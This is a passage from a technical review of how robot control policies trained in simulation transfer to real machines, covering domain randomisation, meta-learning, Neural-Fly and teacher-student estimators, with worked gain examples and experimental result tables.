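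Making a general simulator accurate enough for this guarantee is therefore hopeless for most machines. But the bound has to cover every policy, including those that depend on the simulator's worst errors, while a designer needs only one policy that doesn't depend on them. Aljalbout and colleagues accordingly distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a particular policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large.

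### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation looks for such a policy by training on many simulators at once. With c again standing for the context, it chooses the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E over c drawn from p(c) of [expected return of π in the simulator with context c]

The designer lists the simulator properties that might differ from reality and chooses a range for each. At the start of each episode, the computer draws a value from each range and usually keeps it until the episode ends. The policy runs, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's network so that commands leading to higher returns become more likely. After enough episodes, the designer copies the network to the real machine without further training, hoping that the machine will behave like another simulated system drawn from those ranges.

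Tobin and colleagues used the method for vision, not yet for control. They trained a network to locate simple objects on a table from crude computer-generated pictures with random colours, patterns and lighting, slightly different camera positions and up to ten other objects. On real photographs, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Using the network's estimates, a robot with conventional planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The network learned to ignore clutter only because the training pictures contained it. When they contained no other objects, the error on cluttered scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

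Peng and colleagues applied the idea to dynamics. A robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target on a table. They varied 95 properties, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the damping of each joint, the puck's friction (over a fiftyfold range), sensor noise and the time between commands. They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same target motion. The table shows how often the policies succeeded on the real arm.

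| Training | Memory | Success | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties varied | yes | 89% | 28 |
| Fixed arm masses | yes | 64% | 22 |
| Fixed puck friction | yes | 48% | 27 |
| Fixed time between commands | yes | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | yes | 25% | 12 |
| All properties varied | no | 67% | 12 |
| Nothing varied | no | 0% | 10 |

There were too few trials for the difference between 25% and 29% to be meaningful, but the drop from 89% is large. The two most important items belong to the interface, which fits the earlier calculation that a small delay can destabilise an otherwise safe loop. Tests in simulation can also mislead. The policy trained on a single simulator succeeded in 51% of trials in simulators with random properties but never on the real arm.

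Peng and colleagues also taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which reduced its friction with the table. The policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of trials.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI then tried a machine that is much harder to control, a humanoid hand with 24 joints. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the palm to match a series of target orientations, one after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop, or 80 seconds without reaching a target.

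The researchers measured the real hand and, in simulation, varied most properties around the measured values. Object size varied by 5% either way, friction by 30% and masses by 50%, while joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its normal value. They also added effects missing from the simulator, such as delays, play in the motors, markers that the tracking cameras briefly lost, and small random pushes on the object. The policy received no readings from the hand's own touch and joint sensors, because their errors would have been too hard to simulate.

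| Task | Median successes in simulation | Median on the real hand | Range over ten real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, tracked by markers | 50 | 13 | 1–50 |
| The same, wrist joint locked | 50 | 28.5 | 9–50 |
| Block, located by cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 1–46 |
| Eight-sided prism | 30 | 5 | 1–27 |

The simulated medians of 50 are the maximum score, so they may understate the gap between simulated and real performance. The spread between real trials matters more for safety. With the same policy and the same block, the hand managed 50 turns in one trial but dropped the block or stalled after one turn in another. The hand most often failed by dropping the block while the wrist tilted downwards, and locking that joint more than doubled the median. Sometimes an edge of the object caught in a screw hole that was missing from the simulator. The hand never managed more than a few turns with a sphere,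 perhaps because training hadn't varied how objects roll.

Training without any randomisation gave a median of 0 on the real hand, and leaving out either the varied physics or the added effects gave 2. Andrychowicz and colleagues alternated these trials on the same hand, so wear can't explain the difference. A policy without memory reached only about 3, but the researchers tested it at a different time, after repairs that may have changed the hand. Randomisation also required much more training. Learning the task in one simulator took about 3 years of simulated experience and an hour and a half of computing. Reaching the same level across all the variations took about 100 years of simulated experience and 50 hours of computing.

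Choosing the ranges by hand had required a lot of trial and error on the real robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated it. Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single simulator that matches the measurements, so the lower and upper limits of each property are equal. It then repeats the following steps during training:

1. Pick one property and one of its two limits at random, set the property to that limit, and draw all the others from their current ranges.
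2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
3. Once enough results exist for that limit, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed amount. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

The ranges grow only as fast as the policy learns to handle them. But a wide range for each property doesn't mean the policy can handle every combination. If a failure happens only when three properties all lie in the worst tenth of their ranges, about one trial in a thousand will include it, and it will barely affect average performance.

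An ordinary program calculated the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the policy controlled the hand that carried them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. Training lasted several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 computers with 32 cores each, and the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In its announcement, OpenAI reported a success rate of 60% for scrambles that take 15 face rotations to undo and 20% for the hardest, which take 26. These rates were good enough for a demonstration, since a dropped cube harms nobody, but would be too low for a machine that carries people.

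In the same year, Molchanov and colleagues trained a network in simulation to turn a quadrotor's state directly into commands for its four motors (*Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*). The network stabilised several different real quadrotors, even after a person threw one into the air. Since every quadrotor has four motors, the same outputs fitted each of them, and the policy mainly had to cope with different dynamics.

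### What one policy for every system costs

The one-variable loop from the first section shows what a policy gives up to work on many systems. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − kb, where the designer chooses k and the system determines b. Suppose that b may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 5. A small k makes the weakest system slow, and a large k makes the strongest one overshoot. The best worst case is where the two are equally bad:

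1 − 0.5k = 5k − 1, so k = 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36

Each step then multiplies the error by about 0.82 for the weakest system and −0.82 for the strongest. Since 0.82¹² is about 0.09, cutting the error tenfold can take 12 steps. A designer who knew b would set k = 1/b and remove the whole error in one step. If the designer had measured b only to within 20%, each step would reduce the error to at most a fifth of its size, so two steps would be enough to cut it tenfold.

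As explained in the first section, no fixed gain works if b may have either sign, so more training can't find one. Memory may have helped the arm and the hand partly because it let their policies estimate b from the effects of earlier commands. In 80% of cases, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from the hand policy's memory, after five seconds of simulated handling, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

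### The average system and the worst one

Domain randomisation maximises average performance, so the resulting policy can still be dangerous on a small minority of systems. Suppose that 99% of systems have b = 1 and 1% have b = 5. The average squared error after one step is smallest when k equals the average of b divided by the average of b², which is 1.04/1.24, or about 0.84. The error in the common system then falls by 84% at each step. In the rare system, kb is 4.2, so the error changes sign and more than triples in size at each step. A designer who cared only about the worst case would choose k = 1/3, which is safe for both systems but takes six steps instead of two to cut the error tenfold in the common one.

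A longer test would give the growing swings more weight only if the penalty grew with them, and many reward functions limit the penalty. The hand's policy gained 5 points for each target it reached and lost 20 for dropping the block, so a policy could earn a higher average by reaching more targets even if it also dropped the block more often. That trade-off is unacceptable in safety-critical use, where a failure can kill someone.

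When a policy is trained for the worst case, the result depends on the most extreme system in the range. If the range includes both signs of b, the best worst-case choice is k = 0, a policy that does nothing. Aljalbout and colleagues describe intermediate methods. One, by Pinto and colleagues, trains a second network to apply disturbances that destabilise the policy. Others concentrate training on the simulators where the policy currently does worst. These methods prepare the policy for harder conditions, but only those that the second network or the set of simulators can produce.

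The theoretical guarantees are weaker than the experiments might suggest. Suppose that training uses N equally likely simulators and that the policy's shortfall from the best possible return in each, averaged across the simulators, is δ. No shortfall can be negative, so the shortfall in any one simulator is at most Nδ. The same limit applies to the real system if it exactly matches one of the simulators, but this argument gives no guarantee if it matches none. Even with an exact match, a policy trained on 100 simulators with an average shortfall of 0.5 could fall short by 50 on the real system.

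Real properties such as friction vary continuously, which makes the number of possible systems, N, infinite, so a useful theorem needs further assumptions. According to Xu and Tran, an analysis by Chen and colleagues assumes either that the systems are clearly distinguishable or that behaviour changes smoothly from one to the next. To Xu and Tran's knowledge, every published bound on the gap also assumes at least that the set of possible commands is finite, so none covers their own motor, whose voltage varies continuously. For such a machine, the case for randomisation rests on experiments. Robust control, by contrast, can prove stability in advance for a whole set of linear systems.

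### Current practice

Experiments up to 2019 showed that randomisation can work with a crude simulator, but engineers now usually combine it with a good one. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend modelling everything relevant to the task, making the simulator as accurate as is practical, and using randomisation and related methods for the remaining difference from the real machine. Engineers then test the policy on that machine, correct the simulator and train again. Accuracy still helps because the policy must use a compromise gain that works across all the simulated systems, and narrowing any range by measurement lets it act faster. OpenAI's team also found that a better model of the finger joints significantly improved the robot hand's performance.

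Engineers can also use recordings from the real machine to choose the ranges. Simulation-based inference estimates which combinations of properties could have produced the recorded motion, and training then draws from those combinations. Often several combinations fit the same recording. A block that is hard to push may be heavy, have high friction, or both. Drawing mass and friction independently would include many pairs that don't fit the recordings, such as a heavy block with high friction when the measured resistance was moderate.

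Some differences between simulators and real robots come from safety mechanisms added to the robots. A robot may gradually stop when it loses communication, or be prevented from crossing a virtual wall. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators almost never include such behaviour. The policy then operates with the safety mechanism for the first time on the real machine, possibly during an emergency.

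## Learning how to adapt: meta-learning from 2015

A policy trained to work on many simulated systems loses some performance on each one. In the one-variable loop, a gain that has to suit every b corrects errors far more slowly than a gain chosen for a known b. From about 2015, researchers tried to recover the lost performance by training policies to adapt. In this approach, called meta-learning, a policy is trained on many systems or tasks and scored on how well it performs on each after a little experience with it.

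### Steering and learning at once

The policy faces a system whose context c is hidden but stays fixed. At the start it has only a prior, the probability of each context before any evidence. Each observation updates this to a belief q, and Bayes' rule gives

q_new(c) ∝ q(c) · T(s′ | s, a, c)

so a context gains probability if it made the observed next state s′ likely. The Bayes-adaptive problem is to find the policy that takes both the state and the belief as inputs and earns the highest expected return. As Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, explain, the best policy explores only as far as the new knowledge will raise the return in the time left.

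Control engineers met the same problem much earlier. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named it dual control, because a command both steers the system and provides information about it. Klenske and Hennig (2015) describe how dual control corresponds to Bayesian reinforcement learning in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. A controller can learn some properties by watching, such as how fast a motion dies out by itself, but it can learn b only by issuing a command.

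Suppose the error is 10 and b lies between 0.5 and 5. A command u changes the error to e′ = 10 − b·u, so the controller can calculate b = (10 − e′)/u and remove the remaining error with a second command of e′/b. But it has to choose the first command before it can calculate b. The choice suited to b = 0.5 is k = 2, or u = 20. If b is really 5, this multiplies the error by −9, and a vehicle that was 10 cm from the centre of its lane would end up 90 cm away on the other side. The controller could then calculate b exactly and return the vehicle to the centre at the next step, provided the vehicle had not hit anything.

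Starting with k = 0.2, the gain suited to b = 5, would be safer because no system in the range would then overshoot. The second command would still remove the remaining error. However, a smaller command makes the estimate of b less accurate. If random disturbances move the error by about 0.1 per step, the estimate is off by about 0.1/u, which is 0.05 for a command of 2 but 0.5 for a command of 0.2, as large as the smallest b. Starting with the smaller gain is also safe only if 5 is the upper limit. If b is 15, the first command reverses the error and doubles its size.

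Too much caution can stop a controller from learning at all. Let μ be the mean of the belief about b and σ² its variance. The expected squared error after one command is (e − μu)² + σ²u², which is smallest when

u = μe/(μ² + σ²)

The command shrinks as the uncertainty grows, and a small command does little to reduce the uncertainty. Klenske and Hennig call this the turn-off phenomenon. In the extreme case, where b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, μ is zero and the controller does nothing, however large the error becomes.

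Planning two steps ahead solves this. With an initial error of 10 and no disturbances, doing nothing gives a squared error of 100 at each step. A probing command of 1 changes the error to 9 or 11, for an average squared error of 101, and the next command removes it. The total is about half as large, and the controller can handle a possible reversal of the controls, which no fixed gain can do.

Longer plans quickly become unmanageable. According to Klenske and Hennig, the expected cost has no closed form even with two steps and one unknown. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit solution for a special case with one input whose effects, including their sign, are unknown but lie within known bounds. In a simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because the state was still in a region where learning was not worthwhile. It then issued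 one randomised command and quickly learned the input's effects. The solution has a proven limit on how much disturbances can be amplified, but it assumes that the designer knows the rest of the dynamics.

### Searching for a gait that works

A robot can also adapt by trying behaviours from a prepared collection. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, which *Nature* published the following year, did this with a six-legged robot:

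1. Before deployment, a computer simulates millions of gaits on the undamaged robot. It sorts them by how much of the time each leg touches the ground and keeps the fastest of each kind, about 13,000 in all.
2. After damage, the robot tries a gait whose predicted speed is high or very uncertain, and measures the real speed.
3. A statistical model, which assumes that similar gaits have similar speeds, corrects the predictions for that gait and its neighbours.
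4. The robot repeats steps 2 and 3 until a gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The table compares the results with a standard hand-designed gait that did not adapt. Each median comes from 40 runs.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
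| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Adapting to the four kinds of damage took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials, though one run in 20 took more than 134 seconds. A robot arm tested with 14 different joint faults usually adapted in less than 30 seconds.

None of the simulated robots was damaged, so the damaged robots were outside the training range. The method still worked because the collection happened to include fast gaits that hardly used the missing leg. The robot never diagnosed the fault. Like the pilots in Phatak and Bekey's model, it found a rule that worked without first identifying the system.

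Most of the eight trials failed. Each failure delayed a small walking robot by only a few seconds, but similar failures could crash an aircraft near the ground. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) removed the need to return the robot to a starting point by letting it learn while it continued its task. The damaged robots recovered most of their ability to walk among obstacles.

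### Learning a starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for network weights from which ordinary gradient descent adapts quickly. Their method, MAML, has two nested updates. Let θ stand for the weights and Lᵢ(θ) for the loss on system i, a number that is larger when performance is worse. The inner update takes a gradient step using a little data from that system:

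θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer update changes the starting weights so as to reduce the loss that remains after the inner step:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The numbers α and β set the step sizes. Training repeats both updates over many batches of systems. On a new system, only the inner update runs.

In the one-variable loop, the only weight is the gain k. Starting from an error of 1, let the loss be the squared error after one command, (1 − kb)². The inner update is then k′ = k + 2αb(1 − kb), and the error that remains is

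1 − k′b = (1 − 2αb²)(1 − kb)

Suppose half the training systems have b = 1 and half have b = 2, and α is 0.1. Domain randomisation, which minimises the average loss without an inner step, gives k = 0.6, while MAML gives k = 0.9. The table shows the error after one command, with the original gain and with the updated one.

| System | k = 0.6, before | After | k = 0.9, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
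| b = 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| b = 2 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.80 | −0.16 |
| b = 5 (not in training) | −2.0 | 8.0 | −3.5 | 14.0 |

On the training systems, MAML's starting point leaves less than a third as much squared error after adaptation but more than three times as much before it. This is a poor trade-off if the first attempt is the dangerous one. On the unfamiliar system, the same inner update makes the error much larger, because a step size that suits b = 1 and b = 2 is far too large for b = 5.

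Finn and colleagues tested the method on simulated running robots that had to reach a new speed or change direction. The robots did well after two or three gradient steps, but every step required 20 or 40 attempts of up to 200 commands each. The tests changed the robots' goal but not the robots themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar dynamics.

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea fast enough for a real robot by adapting a model of the dynamics in place of the policy. Every movement shows whether the model's prediction was right, so the robot doesn't need whole attempts to collect data. At each time step, the computer

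1. takes the most recent movements and makes a gradient step from the learned starting weights, so that the model predicts them better;
2. uses the adapted model to compare many possible command sequences and carries out the first command of the best one;
3. discards the adapted weights and returns to the starting ones.

Because every update begins from the same weights, errors can't build up over thousands of steps as they did in the Rohrs counterexample.

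The robot was a small six-legged machine with one motor driving the three legs on each side. Nagabandi and colleagues collected about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf). On these surfaces adaptation made no clear difference. The adaptive model followed the planned path better than an ordinary learned model in five of 12 tests and worse in six, with one tie. The adaptive model did substantially better when the robot had lost a leg, climbed a slope, pulled a load or received wrong information about its own orientation, none of which had occurred in training. An ordinary model that also took gradient steps while running did poorly in these conditions, so the benefit came from the learned starting point as well as the updating.

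### Adapting through memory

The weights can also stay fixed while a recurrent network adapts through its memory, a set of numbers that it updates at every step. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained such a network with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the latest observation, its own previous command, the reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. For each trial, the computer draws a new system and runs several episodes on it, keeping the memory between episodes and clearing it before the next system. Training maximises the total reward over the whole trial, so the network can learn to probe a new system without being programmed to, using early commands that earn little if they make later commands better.

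The recurrent policies for OpenAI's robot hand learned within single episodes in much the same way. In RL², the network also receives the reward during use. The reward is easy to provide in a simulator, but measuring it on a real machine requires a suitable sensor.

Slot-machine problems are a useful test of how well such a network can balance exploring against earning, because mathematicians have worked out very good strategies for them. With five machines of unknown payout and ten pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average, compared with 6.6 for a strategy based on the Gittins index, which is optimal in a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 wins and the Gittins strategy averaged 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as that strategy. The network could therefore represent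 a better strategy than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

Zintgraf and colleagues made the belief explicit by training a recurrent network to output a probability distribution over a short description of the system. The network learns this distribution by predicting past and future states and rewards, and the policy receives it along with the current state. In a small grid with a hidden goal, the policy searched almost as efficiently as the Bayes-optimal policy and went straight to the goal from the third episode on. A common shortcut, in which the agent picks one possible goal and acts as if it were the right one, needed about six episodes.

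Results measured after several episodes can make a method look better than it is. Some tests even let the policy explore for a number of episodes before scoring begins. A machine carrying people usually has only one episode, and Klenske and Hennig point out that a controller in a single continuing run cannot depend on being reset to a known state.

### Neural-Fly

Changing a whole network in flight is slow, and the result is hard to predict. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, therefore let their drone adjust only the last, linear part. They write the unexplained force of the air as

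f ≈ φ(x)·a

where x contains the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands. The network φ stays fixed in flight and supplies features that should apply in any wind, while the coefficients a describe the present wind. During training, a second network tries to tell from the features which wind the data came from, and φ learns to make this impossible. That pushes the information about the wind into a.

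In flight, an adaptive law adjusts *a* using the errors in the predicted force and the drone's position, much as in model reference adaptive control. It also pulls *a* gently towards zero, like the leakage described earlier. Without assuming persistent excitation, the engineers proved that the position error shrinks exponentially to a bounded level, which depends on how well the features fit the real force.

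Training used 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six wind speeds up to 6.1 m/s. The drone then flew a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. The INDI controller estimates the unknown force from measured acceleration.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
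| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate in every wind, including those well above the training range, but its lead over INDI narrowed from 37% at 4.2 m/s to 14% at 12.1 m/s. The features seem to have become less useful as the wind moved further from the training data, while the feedback continued to work. Features learned on another drone, which weighed 1.4 kg, did nearly as well on the 2.6 kg test drone. Both were quadrotors, so this is weak evidence that the features would transfer to aircraft of other shapes.

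### Outside the training range

Later studies show a similar pattern. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, had a simulated humanoid copy recorded human movements while wind and gravity varied. In one version, a sequence model learned to infer the dynamics from recent movements and passed its output to the policy. The table gives the average error in joint position.

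| Training | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| The same, with inferred dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Varied training alone cut the error by 22% out of distribution but raised it by 13% in distribution. Adding the inferred dynamics reversed most of that increase, cutting the in-distribution error by 8%, from 132.7 to 121.5. It cut the out-of-distribution error by only 4%.

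*MetaTune* (2026) describes a meta-learned policy that adjusts a quadrotor's control gains. In a second simulator, the policy reduced tracking error by about 40% in the fastest flights with the strongest disturbances. At 2 m/s, fixed gains did about as well and sometimes slightly better. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance stayed close to the level on familiar tasks when new tasks fell between the training tasks, but dropped further when new tasks lay outside the training range.

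*Learning to Adapt* (2026) reports that a meta-learned controller kept reducing a simulated car's tracking error after the car's parameters shifted, while a comparison method drifted off by metres. The paper describes this shift as moving away from the training distribution but also states that all the tests used settings within the training range, so its claim of generalisation needs careful reading.

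The prior limits these results. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities by new evidence, so a context that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the true context was missing from training, the belief settles on the nearest one that was included, and acting on that belief may be dangerous.

Suppose that training covered b from 0.5 to 5, but the controls are reversed, so b = −1. The closest value in the belief is 0.5, so each command shifts the belief further towards it. The policy therefore adopts the gain suited to b = 0.5, which is k = 2, the highest it uses. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − 2·(−1) = 3, whereas the fixed compromise gain of 0.36 would multiply it by only 1.36. Here adaptation makes the failure faster, and the belief looks more certain as the vehicle leaves the road. The policy's predictions are badly wrong at every step, but this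 doesn't make the belief less certain, because it only compares the known contexts with one another. Neural networks only approximate Bayes' rule, so outside the training range they may not even settle on the nearest context.

Knowing a system's true properties is not always enough either. In the racing experiment of Grooten and colleagues, a policy given the true properties of unusual cars completed laps with 90.9% of them on the Grand Valley circuit. The policy that inferred the properties from experience did so with 98.1%, and one with neither memory nor this information did so with 95.2%.

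One remedy is to let feedback correct whatever the learned model misses. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation*, do this for quadrotors. Let d be the true disturbance, d̂ its estimate and γ the part that the learned model gets wrong. Their estimator adds a correction of L·(d − d̂) to the model's predicted rate of change, so the estimation error ε = d̂ − d follows

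dε/dt = −L·ε − dγ/dt

A constant model error therefore disappears from the estimate, and a changing one leaves an error of at most the maximum rate of change of γ divided by L.

The estimator computes d by subtracting the expected effect of the commands from the measured motion, so the designer must know what the commands do. If the controls are reversed, the estimator treats the wrong response as a disturbance. The controller then issues a command to cancel it, which makes the apparent disturbance larger.

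## Inferring the system from recent experience, 2020 to 2026

A recurrent policy trained by reinforcement learning has to learn from rewards alone which properties of a machine matter and how to recognise them. This wastes information in simulation, where the exact friction, load and motor strength are already known. From 2020, robotics groups used that information to train an estimator. A teacher policy first learns to control the simulated machine with the true properties as an extra input. A student then learns to infer those properties from recent observations and commands. Engineers install only the student on the real machine.

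### From teacher to student

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) brought this method to walking robots in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, borrowing the idea from an earlier way of training driving policies. The easiest version to understand is rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed in *RMA* for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. The context c in their simulator consists of 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground. Training has two phases.

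1. An encoder network μ compresses the context into eight numbers, z = μ(c). The policy π receives z along with the robot's state x and its previous command, and issues the command a(t) = π(x(t), a(t−1), z). Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so z comes to contain whatever about the context helps the robot walk.
2. A third network, φ, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. Training adjusts φ to minimise the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate and the simulator supplies the true z.

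During the second phase, the simulated robot walks using the estimate ẑ instead of z, so the data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause. DAgger lets the learner act for the same reason. The two phases took about 27 hours in total on a desktop computer. On the real robot, φ updates its estimate ten times a second and π issues 100 commands a second.

Estimating z is easier than estimating the context itself. Suppose that a motor of strength s moves a mass m, and that the motion depends only on b = s/m. A strong motor with a heavy load can then behave exactly like a weak motor with a light one, so the policy can estimate b from the history but not s and m separately. It needs only b to control the motion. In simulation, the version that estimated z completed 73.5% of trials, compared with 56.5% for one that estimated the 17 physical numbers. A policy given the true z completed 76.2%,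 and a single policy trained by domain randomisation completed 62.4%.

Lee and colleagues trained their student to match both the teacher's commands and its encoding, and gave it two seconds of history. When they trained a student network directly by reinforcement learning, without the teacher, it never learned to balance.

### What a student cannot learn from a teacher

Squared error has a side effect when the history is ambiguous. For a given history h, the expected error of an estimate ẑ is

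E[(ẑ − z)² | h] = (ẑ − E[z | h])² + Var(z | h)

The best estimate is therefore the average of z over all the systems that could have produced this history. More training doesn't remove the variance term.

Acting on an average over possible systems can be dangerous. In the one-variable loop, let the error be 10 and let b be 0.5 or 5 with equal probability. The teacher knows b, so it commands 20 or 2 and removes the error in one step. A student that copies the teacher's commands without any history issues their average, 11, which changes the error to 4.5 on the weak system and −45 on the strong one. A student that estimates b instead starts with the average value, 2.75, and commands 10/2.75, or about 3.6, which leaves an error of 8.2 or −8.2. After one step, both students can infer b from the history and remove the remaining error, but a vehicle steered by the first student may already have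 left the road.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" if its student can learn only such an average. A related problem is exploration. A teacher that already has the value of b gains nothing from probing commands, so its demonstrations contain none. If b is +1 or −1, the average command is zero, so a student that copies commands could get stuck in the turn-off phenomenon. Networks trained on reward, as in RL², don't have this limitation. Walking robots largely avoid the problem because every step tests the ground and the motors. A car on a straight road gets much less information from its ordinary commands.

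One remedy is to change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) lowers the teacher's reward when its commands differ from the student's. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher to information that is also in the student's observations. With either method, the teacher may perform less well so that the student can imitate it.

### Walking robots outdoors

Results on real robots were much better than those warnings might suggest. Lee and colleagues trained their student policy only on rigid simulated ground, with hills, steps and stairs, but it enabled real ANYmal robots to walk through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. On moss it averaged 0.45 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s for a conventional controller. It also controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition, without a failure.

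The robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg payload, which made up 22.7% of the total weight and had never appeared in training. The conventional controller couldn't climb any steps with that load. A longer history helped most with obstacles and pushes. Under a sideways force of 50 newtons in simulation, a student policy with two seconds of history strayed 35.5% less from its path than one with 0.02 seconds. The length of the history made little difference on uniform slopes.

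Kumar and colleagues tested the A1 with loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, although the training loads stopped at 6 kg. They report a high success rate at 12 kg, in five trials per load. The robot also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic on its feet, in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, two of the eight numbers in ẑ changed when the feet began to slip and stayed at their new values while the robot was on the oil. The robot roughly regained its original rhythm.

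Without the estimator, the heavily loaded robot rarely fell but mostly stopped moving forward. If a robot works near people, stopping might be better than falling.

On stairs along a hiking trail, which had no counterpart in training, the A1 succeeded in 70% of trials. Calling the stairs "unseen" probably overstates their novelty, because neither robot used cameras. A robot without cameras senses a stair only as a foothold higher or lower than the last, which rough simulated ground also provides. The lack of cameras also limits what a policy can infer from any history. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. The same limit applies to ice on a road if the policy can recognise it only by slipping.

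### Unusual cars and true properties

The Gran Turismo 7 experiment described earlier, with the most unusual 20% of cars held back, gives a more controlled test on unfamiliar machines. Its adaptive policy came from SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control), which Sony AI researchers released in November 2025. SPARC trains the teacher and student at the same time, whereas rapid motor adaptation requires engineers to choose one version of the teacher before training the student. The student drives, reinforcement learning uses the resulting experience to improve the teacher, and the student's estimator learns to match the teacher's current z. The student then copies the rest of the teacher's network. Because z keeps changing during training, the estimator has to keep adjusting.

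Grooten and colleagues compared five policies. For each policy, the table shows the percentage of held-out cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| Observation and recent history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
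| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Observation and true car properties | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

Rapid motor adaptation did poorly on the Nürburgring even with familiar cars, completing laps with 88.0% of them, compared with 95.9% for the policy without memory. Its low score with unusual cars is therefore partly due to a training problem as well as a failure to generalise. Grooten and colleagues blame the choice of a single teacher version. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original method, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original would race.

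The policy that received the true properties did worst on two of the three tracks, although with familiar cars it matched or beat every other policy on all three. The likely reason, given in the first section, is that unusual properties are unfamiliar inputs. For example, if the cars in training weigh between 900 and 2,000 kg, nothing in training determines how the network responds to a 150 kg kart. SPARC instead uses an estimator that has learned to produce the encodings of familiar cars, so it will probably encode the kart as the familiar car that responds most like it, which the rest of the network can handle.

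The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The policy given the true properties had no memory, so it differed from SPARC in two ways, and nobody tested a policy with both the true properties and memory. The narrow lead of the policy with the true properties on the Nürburgring is well within the variation between training runs. That policy also did well when only the mass and power of one car changed. Outside the training range of 75% to 125%, it completed laps in 99.3% of the combinations, compared with 99.9% for SPARC and 98.8% for the policy without memory. Two smoothly varying numbers may be easier to extrapolate than a long list that includes the type of engine and drive train. Still, a designer who can measure a machine's properties should check that they lie within the training range before giving them to the policy.

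Those high percentages also show that cars outside the range aren't always hard to drive. Heavy cars with weak engines, for example, are easy. Most of the failures involved light cars with powerful engines.

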